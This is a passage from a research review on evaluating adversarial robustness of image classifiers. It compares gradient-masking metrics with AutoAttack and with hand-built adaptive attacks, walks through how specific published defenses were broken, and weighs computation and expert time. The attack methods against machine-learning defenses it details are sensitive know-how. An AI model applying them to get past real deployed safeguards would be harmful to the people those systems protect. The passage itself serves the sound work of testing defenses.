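Gomes's validation relied on AutoAttack being right. The planted examples don't, because anyone can run the modified classifier on the planted point and see that the predicted class changes. A perfect attack would score 1.0, so a lower score means that the attack missed planted examples, not just that two attacks disagreed. Comparing the score with random guessing shows how much of a high score is due to an easy task. Researchers need stronger attacks only to measure how often a failed test leads to a broken defense.

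The certainty applies only to the modified classifier. Its planted example is a random point at the edge of the budget, while real adversarial examples depend on the original last layer and may be harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the results do not show directly how often a sound evaluation would fail the test.

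The test only checks whether the attack succeeds, so it works for both black-box and gradient attacks, whereas most of the six indicators require a gradient attack. But the evaluator must be able to retrain the network's last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to an ensemble with several last layers and to a network that compares features with fixed class prototypes. They expect classifiers that use generative models to be harder, and they want researchers who invent unusual defenses to design their own version of the test.

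## The case that only attacks count

Every diagnostic in the previous section relies on an attack for the final judgment. Many researchers who break defenses go further and accept only adversarial examples as evidence of how robust a model is. They disagree about which attacks an evaluator has to run. Croce and Hein see a strong fixed ensemble as the minimum for any new defense, while Tramèr and colleagues see it as a sanity check to run before an attack designed for that defense.

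### A fixed ensemble as the minimum

Croce and Hein base their argument on a re-evaluation with AutoAttack of more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than published. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack. In nine comparisons on defenses with random components, all the AutoAttack results were lower than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

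The median drop for the 49 models was only 3.9 points, so the typical evaluation was slightly optimistic, but about a quarter were badly wrong. These were concentrated among the models with the highest published robust accuracy. Of the top five among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, four lost more than 20 points and ended up below the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, which was then about two years old. Someone choosing a defense by its published robust accuracy would probably have picked a weak one.

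These results didn't require any insight into the individual defenses. One component of AutoAttack, targeted APGD-DLR, gave a lower robust accuracy than published on 45 of the 49 models, with the same settings throughout. Croce and Hein note that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues could contain poor evaluations. They blame the lack of a protocol that works without tuning for each new defense. If a defense's inventors choose the step size, the loss and the number of iterations, a bad choice makes their defense look better, and they have little reason to notice. A fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack doesn't leave those choices to them.

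The sample may even make the field's defenses look stronger than they are, because Croce and Hein could test only models they could obtain or retrain. Several developers did not reply or could not supply a model.

### Thirteen defenses broken by hand

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. By their account, four of the papers had no adaptive evaluation. They circumvented all thirteen defenses, and the inventors of twelve confirmed the results.

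The table shows six cases in which the accuracies before and after are easy to compare. All six use CIFAR-10, and accuracies are in percent. The budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031.

| Defense | Budget | Original attack | New attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50 | 0.16 | Average the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations |
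| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 | Remove numerically unstable steps |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48 | 0 | Larger steps, more iterations, then a different kind of attack |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 8/255 | 57 | 43.9 | Include the defense's random mixing of images |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35 | 15 | Average the gradient over the defense's random masks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 30 | 11 | Attack only the detector that matters |

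Some of these repairs were routine. For the diverse ensemble, tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 iterations instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Other repairs required reading the code or rethinking the attack's goal, as the next two cases show.

#### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's defense replaces one ten-class network with many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question. Each class has a codeword, a list of the answers the networks should give for it. For example, the codeword for "cat" might be 0110 and the one for "dog" 1011. If the four networks return 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the defense predicts "cat" because its codeword is closest. Because each network learns a different task, an attack that fools one of them should often fail on the others, and the remaining answers should still identify the right class.

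Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray, so no classifier could get more than about one image in ten right. The defense's inventors had taken the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

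The cause was in the code. It squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, took the logarithm, and passed the result to a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. These steps would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers round the intermediate values, which makes the gradient unreliable.

The new attack left out the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This reduced accuracy to below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked toward each of the nine wrong classes separately, used five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example that PGD reached at an intermediate step. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with 57% in the original paper.

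#### Asymmetrical adversarial training

The second defense, by Yin and colleagues, was a harder case. It adds ten detectors, one for each class, to an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training teaches the "dog" detector to give real dogs a high score and perturbed images of anything else a low one. When the classifier predicts "dog", the "dog" detector rejects the image if its score is too low. An attacker therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector for the wrong class that the classifier predicts.

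Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to survive. It was simple, nothing in it seemed likely to mask gradients, and its inventors had written an adaptive attack for it. That attack first changed the classifier's answer. It then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for the correct class y:

max h_i(x′), over all i ≠ y

Here h_i is the score from the detector for class i. Suppose the image shows a cat, the classifier now labels it "dog", and the "truck" detector has the highest score. The attack then tries to raise the "truck" detector's score, which the defense doesn't use, while the "dog" detector still rejects the image. Even an attack that finds the exact maximum of this loss could fail.

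The repaired attack chooses one wrong class t in advance. With z for the classifier's scores, it first raises

z_t(x′) − max z_i(x′), over all i ≠ t

until the classifier answers t by a small margin. It then raises only h_t(x′), the score of the one detector that can reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues ran it for 100 PGD steps toward each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. When they set the threshold so that the detectors rejected 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defense, which classifies with the detectors alone, fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below ordinary adversarial training.

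*Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes that a metric could reveal gradient masking without an attack designed for each defense. In this case, Tramèr and colleagues found no masking. The original evaluation failed because its attack optimized the wrong objective, which a metric that examines only the classifier's gradients cannot detect.

#### Their view of automated evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can evaluate defenses comprehensively. Their informal "no-free-lunch" theorem holds that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This applies to their own thirteen attacks too, and they ask researchers not to reuse those as templates. Several of the defenses' inventors had made this mistake by borrowing an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defense.

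They also point out that AutoAttack had been tried on four of their thirteen defenses and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. The published figures partly support this. On k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy and the hand-built attack left 0.16%, although the two teams used different networks. On two others, the diverse ensemble and Pang and colleagues' network with a changed training loss, AutoAttack alone cut accuracy to about zero. Results for ME-Net were mixed. AutoAttack left 18.2% accuracy for the plain version and 26.3% for the adversarially trained one, while the hand-built attack left 15% and 32%. The models may not have been identical, but evidently an attack that experts design for one defense is not always stronger than AutoAttack.

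AutoAttack also cannot directly test defenses that reject suspicious inputs, such as Yin and colleagues' detectors. Work in 2025 and 2026 on language-model defenses reached similar conclusions about the need for adaptive attacks.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent image classifier did very well against AutoAttack and then lost most of its apparent robustness. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed this defense, which needs no adversarial training. It feeds the network several copies of the image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with random noise, small shifts, and slight changes in contrast and color. It also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers unchanged.

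The defense combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop a single fooled layer from deciding the outcome. Suppose three predictors give these scores:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor 3 (fooled) | 0 | 20 |

"Dog" has the higher average score, 7.3 to 2.3. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of its scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −20 for "cat" and −3, −2 and 0 for "dog". It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which is 0 for both, and takes the median for each class, so "cat" wins, 0 to −2. For predictions from layers of one network, the defense uses the value at another fixed rank instead of the median.

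The rule also makes gradient attacks harder. The median depends mainly on whichever predictor is in the middle, so the gradient mostly shows how to change that one, and it changes abruptly when another predictor moves into the middle. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe it as a game of cat and mouse for the attacker. The random noise adds to the difficulty.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, comparable to the three best models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they reported about 48%, five percentage points above the best existing defense. When they applied CrossMax to ten ordinary networks with no other protection, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 6/255 was 17 times that of a standard ensemble. But in this test they ran only the two APGD attacks, both of which need useful gradients,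 so the comparison cannot show whether the gain came from robustness or masking.

They also argued that the model was robust because, when they optimized an image to fool it, the changes looked like features of the target class instead of noise. They hypothesized that a model whose adversarial examples typically make sense to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, disputed this. The group included Carlini and Tramèr. They noticed signs of masking first. The loss surface was full of spikes, and in a test with planted adversarial examples, of the kind that Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to pass at least 95% of the time, the pass rate was only 60%. They then built an adaptive attack. The corrected version of their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives these robust accuracies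 in percent:

| Dataset | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9 | 13.6 |

The defense is therefore still somewhat robust, but much less than AutoAttack had indicated. Its 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of what Mądry and colleagues' network keeps under AutoAttack.

### What an adversarial example proves

The first version of that re-evaluation contained an error, and its discovery illustrates the main argument for attacks. Zhang and colleagues first reported that their attack cut the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), written by the defense's co-inventor, describes trying to reproduce the attack and measuring how far it had changed the images. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255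 of its starting image, but that image was the output of the previous round, so the changes added up. They reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could have reached 160/255, almost two thirds of the full pixel range. The attackers confirmed the mistake on December 10, 2024, less than three weeks after posting their paper, and the corrected figures followed.

Fort could settle the matter because an adversarial example is something that anyone can check. Given an original image x with label y and a modified image x′, the checker needs to establish three things:

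- x′ lies within the budget, which takes a subtraction.
- The model does not return y for x′, which takes one run of the model.
- y is still the right label for x′.

It doesn't matter how the attacker found x′, or whether the method was clever, lucky or badly explained. If the model fails on k of n test images, counting those it already gets wrong without an attack, then its true robust accuracy R on those images satisfies

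R ≤ 1 − k/n

Later work can only lower that bound, unless someone shows that some of the examples were invalid.

A masking metric gives no such inequality. In Gomes's study, two networks with the same FGSM-PGD cosine differed widely in robust accuracy under AutoAttack. To bound R from below, a measurement would have to cover every point within the budget. Certification does this, while CLEVER only estimates it. Gomes hoped for a metric that would do for masking what validation accuracy does for overfitting. But validation accuracy directly estimates accuracy on new images, with an error that statisticians can calculate, and nobody has established a comparable link between a masking score and robust accuracy.

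The three checks are less simple when a defense is randomized, because one wrong answer proves little. Tramèr and colleagues found that one such classifier misclassified unmodified images in 5% to 10% of runs, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. An evaluator has to run the model many times on each image and report how often it fails.

The original label of an attacked image can also be in doubt. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled a stronger version of the defense within the 8/255 limit, and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly chose the same classes as the model, which were road for an image of a house and mountain for an image of the sea. If the attack has changed an image's true class, the model's new answer isn't an error. Two selected images and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence that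 this is common, but the usual practice assumes that it never happens at 8/255.

High accuracy can count against a defense when the attacker is allowed to make large changes. Tramèr and colleagues were skeptical of a defense that claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker had altered 55 pixels, because earlier work had shown that altering 25 is enough to make people change their answer.

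Fort's own adaptive attack, which stayed within the limit, left the stronger version with a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is well above the near-zero figure Fort was disputing, but well below the 48% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported under AutoAttack. Both sides therefore agree that AutoAttack overestimated this defense's robustness, and disagree only about how robust it is.

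### What a failed attack proves

The inequality helps only when an attack succeeds. A failed attack gives no lower bound on robustness, and neither does a good masking score. Supporters of masking metrics can fairly reply that an evaluator who publishes "60% robust accuracy" is asking readers to trust the search on the 60 of every 100 images that the attack failed to break. Readers need a reason to believe that the search was good, and the bound doesn't provide one.

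Researchers who insist on attacks also use other evidence to judge whether an attack is strong enough. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after reducing the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' defense to 11%. They did not expect to get much lower because the defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and because their own attack was simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the number of PGD steps and adding ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They also noted that optimizing an image against the detectors produced recognizable pictures of the target class, as it does with other robust models.

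The last of these reasons looks weaker since the "ensemble everything everywhere" case, where Fort and Lakshminarayanan relied on much the same observation. Extra steps and restarts are better evidence, but they mainly test whether the search has stalled. They would not have exposed the mistake in Yin and colleagues' original loss, because the extra steps would still have optimized the wrong objective.

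Checks of this kind often gave Tramèr and colleagues their first lead. In a speech-recognition defense, an attack with no limit on distortion did not always succeed, which convinced them that the original evaluation contained an error. In another paper, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with a margin loss, although the two usually differ by a few points. They traced the gap to a missing sign function in the PGD code. In Pang and colleagues' network, which was trained with a changed loss, they found the highest class score near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant, which should make no difference, reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. They then wrote a loss that measured the distance to each class's target point directly, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

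The same approach still finds errors. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting, tested several attacks with a budget of 255/255, at which accuracy should be zero. Every iterative attack that used the cross-entropy loss left one type of network with accuracy above zero, in one case 16%. The researchers concluded that the gradients were masked and worked to improve APGD before they relied on its results.

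Some researchers publish evidence that their own evaluation is flawed but don't act on it. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) examines a defense that a leading security conference had accepted. According to Carlini, the figures in the defense's paper contained all the evidence needed to see that its evaluation was wrong. The code had a bug, and changing one line reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

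In all these cases, someone used a quick measurement to decide where to look, then ran an attack to establish how robust the model was. The argument from checkable examples allows masking metrics to guide the search but not to replace the attack. A metric that shows no masking gives at most one more reason to trust a failed attack, and the strength of that reason depends on how often the metric has missed masked defenses before.

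## How much computation the metrics save

Gomes's masking metrics need much less computation than AutoAttack. The saving is largest on robust models and smaller on defenses that AutoAttack breaks easily. The metrics also save less compared with newer attacks, some of which run five to ten times faster than AutoAttack.

### Counting passes through the network

A forward pass runs the network once and returns its class scores. A backward pass works back through the network to compute a gradient, so each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted the passes that AutoAttack's standard version makes for one image. They used Croce and Hein's default settings: 100 iterations per gradient-based run, nine target classes for each of the two targeted attacks, and 5,000 queries for Square Attack.

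| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

FAB makes two forward passes per iteration and three more per target class. Square Attack accounts for just over half of the total.

The FGSM-PGD cosine in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* uses one gradient for FGSM and ten for PGD. At two passes per gradient, that is 22 passes, or about 1/440 of AutoAttack's 9,727. PGD collinearity uses the same PGD run, so it adds no passes. Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), the attack-free score by Wang and colleagues, takes three passes: one to predict the class of an unlabeled image and two to compute the gradient.

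AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and drops each image as soon as one attack breaks it, so only an image that survives all four takes the full 9,727 passes. An image that APGD-CE breaks takes at most 200, so the average number of passes per image rises with the model's robustness.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports how many passes AutoAttack made over the CIFAR-10 test set for 35 models. Dividing by the 10,000 test images gives about 6,410 passes per image for the most robust model, which kept 65.88% accuracy, and 540 for a regularization defense that kept only 1.35%. The cosine takes 22 passes for either model, so AutoAttack needs about 290 times as many on the first and 25 times as many on the second. The second model is the kind that a masking metric should expose, since it kept 52.77% accuracy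 under PGD.

The computation saved also depends on the number of images. Gomes averaged the metrics over 5,000 images per model but apparently attacked only about 200. If so, the cosine would have taken about a tenth as much computation as AutoAttack for a typical robust model. Nothing suggests that the cosine needs 5,000 images, but a fair comparison requires using the same number for both methods or explaining why one needs fewer.

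### Measured run times

The main text of Gomes's preprint gives no run times for the metrics, but timings of AutoAttack allow a rough estimate. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoAttack took 41 minutes on a single GPU to test an adversarially trained WideResNet-28 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an average of 6,683 passes per image. At the same speed per pass, the cosine would take about eight seconds.

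Pass counts predict run time poorly across different networks. AutoAttack made about 5,800 passes per image on a small ResNet-18 and about 5,700 on a large vision transformer, but it took 9 minutes on the ResNet-18 and 101 minutes on the transformer.

Wang and colleagues report 5.4 hours for AutoAttack and 18.2 seconds for SGA, both on one H100 GPU. But AutoAttack ran on 1,000 images against one large vision transformer, while SGA scored 14 models on ten images each. Per image and model, AutoAttack took about 19.4 seconds and SGA about 0.13 seconds, which makes SGA about 150 times faster.

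Even this factor is only a rough guide, because the 14 models differ in size. SGA's time also includes loading all 14 models, and with only ten images per model, the loading time is not negligible. A count of passes alone would put SGA's advantage at well over a thousandfold. FGSM, an actual attack though a weak one, took 19.4 seconds for the same 14 models and ten images, so SGA is no faster. CLEVER, which samples many gradients around each image, took four minutes.

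SGA saves computation in large part because it needs so few images. With ten images, it ranked 83.7% of model pairs in the same order as PGD, and with one image it ranked 78.3% in the same order. Robust accuracy measured on ten images would have a standard error of around 15 percentage points, because each image gives only a yes-or-no result. A continuous score can provide more information per image, although SGA uses that information only to rank models.

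### Faster attacks

#### Leaving out parts of AutoAttack

Melis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with one, two, three and all four of its attacks to measure what each contributes. The table compares the WideResNet-28 with a sparse ResNet-18 that relies on obfuscated gradients. Accuracies are in percent, and times are for 1,000 images.

| Attacks run | WideResNet: robust accuracy | Passes per image | Seconds | Sparse ResNet: robust accuracy | Passes per image | Seconds |
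|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 71.4 | 196 | 73 | 34.4 | 142 | 21 |
| + targeted APGD-DLR | 67.8 | 1,440 | 556 | 23.3 | 610 | 197 |
| + FAB | 67.8 | 3,290 | 1,257 | 23.3 | 1,210 | 362 |
| + Square | 67.8 | 6,683 | 2,452 | 13.7 | 1,766 | 693 |

On the WideResNet, the last two attacks more than quadrupled the run time but broke no more images. The results were almost the same for the other two robust models. On the sparse network, however, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

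The older results by Croce and Hein agree. Targeted APGD-DLR alone gave a robust accuracy within one percentage point of the full ensemble's on 23 of their 28 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of about 8/255. Its estimate was almost 14 points too high for the k-winners-take-all network and between one and about four points too high for the other four models. The published robust accuracy of all five had been more than 20 points too high.

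An evaluator could therefore save computation by using a masking metric to decide how much of AutoAttack to run. The evaluator would compute the cosine first, run only the two APGD attacks on models with a good score, and run the full ensemble on the rest. For the WideResNet, this would take about 1,460 passes per image instead of 6,683 and give the same robust accuracy. But if the sparse network also scored well, the evaluator would report a robust accuracy of 23.3% instead of 13.7%. Melis and colleagues did not test such a rule. The full ensemble also needed fairly few passes on the sparse network, because attacks succeeded early on most images.

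#### Adaptive Auto Attack

Liu and colleagues designed a faster attack called Adaptive Auto Attack, or A3. Despite its name, it follows the same rules for every model, as AutoAttack does.

A3 attacks the images in several rounds, starting each round by pushing every image in a direction that raises some class scores and lowers others. Earlier attacks chose these directions at random. Liu and colleagues found that the successful directions for a given model tend to share a pattern, such as lowering the score of the correct class. A3 records this pattern in the first round and favors it in later ones.

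On Adversarial Interpolation, robust accuracy was 40.01% with the recorded pattern, 42.52% with random directions and 55.47% with the pattern reversed. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the three results were within about half a percentage point of each other.

The larger saving probably comes from dropping hard images. Before each new round, A3 sorts the images by loss and stops attacking those with the lowest loss, which are the least likely to be misclassified. It drops 10% of the images after the first round, then steadily more, up to 97%, and gives the remaining images more iterations. AutoAttack, by contrast, uses most of its passes on images that it never causes the model to misclassify. A3 may miss a real adversarial example for an image it drops, though dropping images cannot produce a false one.

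On 47 models, AutoAttack made on average 10.4 times as many forward passes and 5.4 times as many backward passes as A3. A3 still gave robust accuracies that were lower by 0.1 percentage points on average. The next table shows passes per image for six of the CIFAR-10 models, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | AutoAttack: robust accuracy | AutoAttack: passes | A3: robust accuracy | A3: passes |
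|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (adversarial training) | 65.88 | 6,410 | 65.78 | 669 |
| Carmon (adversarial training) | 59.53 | 5,880 | 59.42 | 611 |
| Atzmon (overconfident) | 40.22 | 4,140 | 39.83 | 408 |
| Feature Scatter | 36.62 | 3,820 | 36.31 | 1,646 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 36.45 | 3,850 | 36.21 | 1,673 |
| Regularization defense | 1.35 | 540 | 0.89 | 333 |

On the model by Gowal and colleagues, AutoAttack takes about 290 times as much computation as the cosine, but A3 takes only 30 times as much. A3 saves much less over AutoAttack on Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, so it takes about 75 times as much computation as the cosine there.

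#### Choosing better targets

Melamed and colleagues proposed MALT, an attack that changes only how targeted APGD picks its target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the easiest one to reach may not be among those nine.

Suppose that "fox" trails the correct class by 2 points and "wolf" trails it by 3. If changing the image by one unit closes the gap to "fox" by 1 point and the gap to "wolf" by 3, then "fox" is two units away and "wolf" is one. AutoAttack would rank "fox" first because its gap is smaller, but MALT divides each gap by the rate at which the gap closes and ranks "wolf" first. That rate is the length of the difference between the correct class's gradient and the other class's gradient. The calculation is exact for a linear model and approximate for a neural network. On one ImageNet photograph, the class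 that MALT reached had the 52nd-highest score.

MALT makes 100 backward passes to rank the 100 highest-scoring classes, then runs APGD toward the best nine, for a total of 1,900 passes. On nine robust models, it ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack breaks more images early and so runs its later attacks on fewer images. Robust accuracy under MALT was the same as under AutoAttack or up to 0.07 points lower. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack called BETA ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on the top RobustBench models, and that AutoAttack's estimate was no better.

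#### Letting the evaluator set the cost

AutoAttack has a fixed configuration, so an evaluator with little computing time cannot accept a less accurate result in exchange for a shorter run. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of attacks with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They started from a pool of attacks and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack brought the greatest improvement per pass on 17 training models. Each attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model, so a single evaluation gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each one.

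They then tested the ensembles on 13 other models and compared each with the best results the entire pool could achieve. For attacks limited by overall distance, the ensemble that used the least computation did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models. For attacks limited by the largest pixel change, it did so on nine. AutoAttack made up to 7,566 passes per image at its usual budget, so the ensemble saves at most about half the computation at a single budget. It may save nothing on weak models, because its attacks keep searching for a smaller change after they have fooled the model.

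The ensembles are nested, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue only if necessary. More passes can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so someone checking whether a new defense beats an older one's published figure can stop as soon as the new defense's accuracy falls below that figure.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) combines an attack with measurements that require little computation. It studies how comparisons between models change at larger perturbation budgets, using quantities that a short evaluation already produces.

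These faster methods weaken the case for using metrics to save computation on ordinary adversarially trained models, because an evaluator can now get an estimate as good as AutoAttack's with a fraction of the computation. The case remains stronger for masked models. A3, MALT and the ensembles by Scionis and colleagues all rely on gradients, so they save computation partly by leaving out Square Attack. A3 did well on several defenses whose robustness PGD overestimates, but its main comparison did not include the k-winners-take-all network, on which AutoAttack's gradient-based components did badly.

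### Where the cost still matters

For a single CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack's running time is hardly a reason to accept weaker evidence. On the GPU that Melis and colleagues used, AutoAttack would take about seven hours to evaluate the WideResNet on the full test set of 10,000 images, and the two APGD attacks alone would take about an hour and a half.

Some researchers still find the full evaluation too computationally demanding. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cites limited computing resources as its reason for evaluating its CIFAR models on a quarter of the test images, with 40 attack steps instead of 100. It also omits FAB, which it considers too weak to affect the results. The smaller sample matters little because 2,500 images still give a standard error of about one percentage point. Using fewer steps is riskier because it can only make the models look more robust, though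 the paper argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early.

Each pass takes longer on a larger model. Spending a little over five hours on 1,000 images for one vision transformer is manageable for a published defense, but not for routine checks. Vision-language models that answer questions about images are slower still. SGA took 103.8 seconds to rank five of them with ten images each, or about two seconds per image per model, even though it computes only one gradient. An attack with thousands of passes per image would take far longer.

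For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged over 20 runs of the model at each step of APGD and Square Attack, which multiplies the number of passes. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that small random changes in the model can undo them. They also ran APGD without specific target classes and cut Square Attack to 1,000 iterations to save time. An image that survives these attacks still takes about 28,000 passes, almost three times as many as in the standard version of AutoAttack. For the defense ME-Net, they tested only 1,000 images because of the computation required.

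A masking metric also takes more computation on such a defense, because without averaging, the randomness alone would make successive gradients disagree and lower the cosine. With 20 gradients averaged per step, the cosine would take 440 passes, still only about 1/64 of the attack's computation.

Diffusion-based defenses take even more computation to evaluate. They clean an image with a generative model that removes noise in many small steps, so one pass through the defense can require dozens of network evaluations. If cleaning takes 50 steps and the evaluator averages over 20 runs, an image that survives the attack would need about 1.4 million network evaluations under the randomized version of AutoAttack and 22,000 for the cosine. Even the metric then takes substantial computation, and an evaluator would probably have to use a small sample of images for both.

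The metrics are better suited to repeated checks during training. Checking the WideResNet on 1,000 images after each of 200 epochs would take up to 136 hours with AutoAttack and about 27 minutes with the cosine. Adversarial training already runs PGD on every training image, so a developer who stores the gradients can compute PGD collinearity with almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues tracked a similar measure in this way.

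Large collections of models present a similar problem. For 1,000 networks like the WideResNet, with 1,000 images each, the full AutoAttack would take about four weeks on one GPU, the two APGD attacks about six days and the cosine a little over two hours. But a ten-step PGD attack would also take about two hours, and it gives an upper bound on each network's robustness, which the cosine does not. Since computing the cosine already includes a ten-step PGD run, an evaluator can get both results in about the time needed for one and use the cosine to judge how far to trust PGD's result.

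## How much expert time can be saved

AutoAttack can run unattended on a GPU overnight, but an adaptive attack also takes a person's time. Someone has to get the defense's code running, work out how the defense changes the model, replace the parts that have no usable gradient, choose a loss, and revise all of this when the attack fails. Gomes hoped that masking metrics would spare researchers this work.

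### How long an adaptive attack takes

In the few published estimates, breaking a defense takes an expert a few hours. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reports taking two and a half hours from first inspecting a defense's code to breaking it. Carlini calls this fairly typical and says the attacks on the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand took similarly long. At that rate, all thirteen would have taken about 33 hours, less than a working week. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, writes that breaking a published defense typically takes "just a few hours of work".

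The honeypot defense by Shan and colleagues is an example of what experts spend these hours on. During training, the defender plants a backdoor, a fixed change to an image that always makes the network misclassify it. An attacker's search tends to end up near this backdoor. A detector then rejects any image whose features inside the network resemble those of backdoored images.

Carlini first combined two aims in one loss, fooling the classifier and reducing that resemblance. He found by trial and error that a weight of 5 on the second aim was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked. The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, but Carlini's attack reduced it to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

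The second attack alternated between the aims. While the classifier was right, the attack worked on fooling it, but removed from each step whatever would make the image easier to detect. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack worked only on evading the detector. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02. Shan and colleagues changed their defense in response.

All of this was ordinary gradient descent. The defense's inventors had tried the first of these losses themselves without success, and Carlini could not explain why they had failed. Carlini had already helped break about thirty defenses by then, so two and a half hours is an estimate for one of the most practiced people in the field. Nobody seems to have timed a range of evaluators, and a beginner might need days or never succeed.

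The estimate also leaves out the time needed to get a defense running. According to *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020), the defense's inventors supplied their source code, but published code often doesn't run. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defenses for *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of automated attackers, they chose 211 papers with public code and got only 46 to run. Most of the rest still didn't work after a few hours of manual effort, largely because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Getting a defense to run can therefore take longer than breaking it, and a masking metric saves none of that time because computing it also requires a running model.

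### What a masking metric saves

A metric can save the time an evaluator would otherwise lose by trusting a bad result. On Feature Scatter, for example, the low FGSM-PGD cosine would have been a reason to keep looking, but the evaluator would still have had to discover, without help from the cosine, that the attack needed a different loss. Pintor and colleagues suggest fixes to go with their indicators, though the hardest fixes still need a person. Neither the cosine nor the indicators show how much robustness will remain once the attack works.

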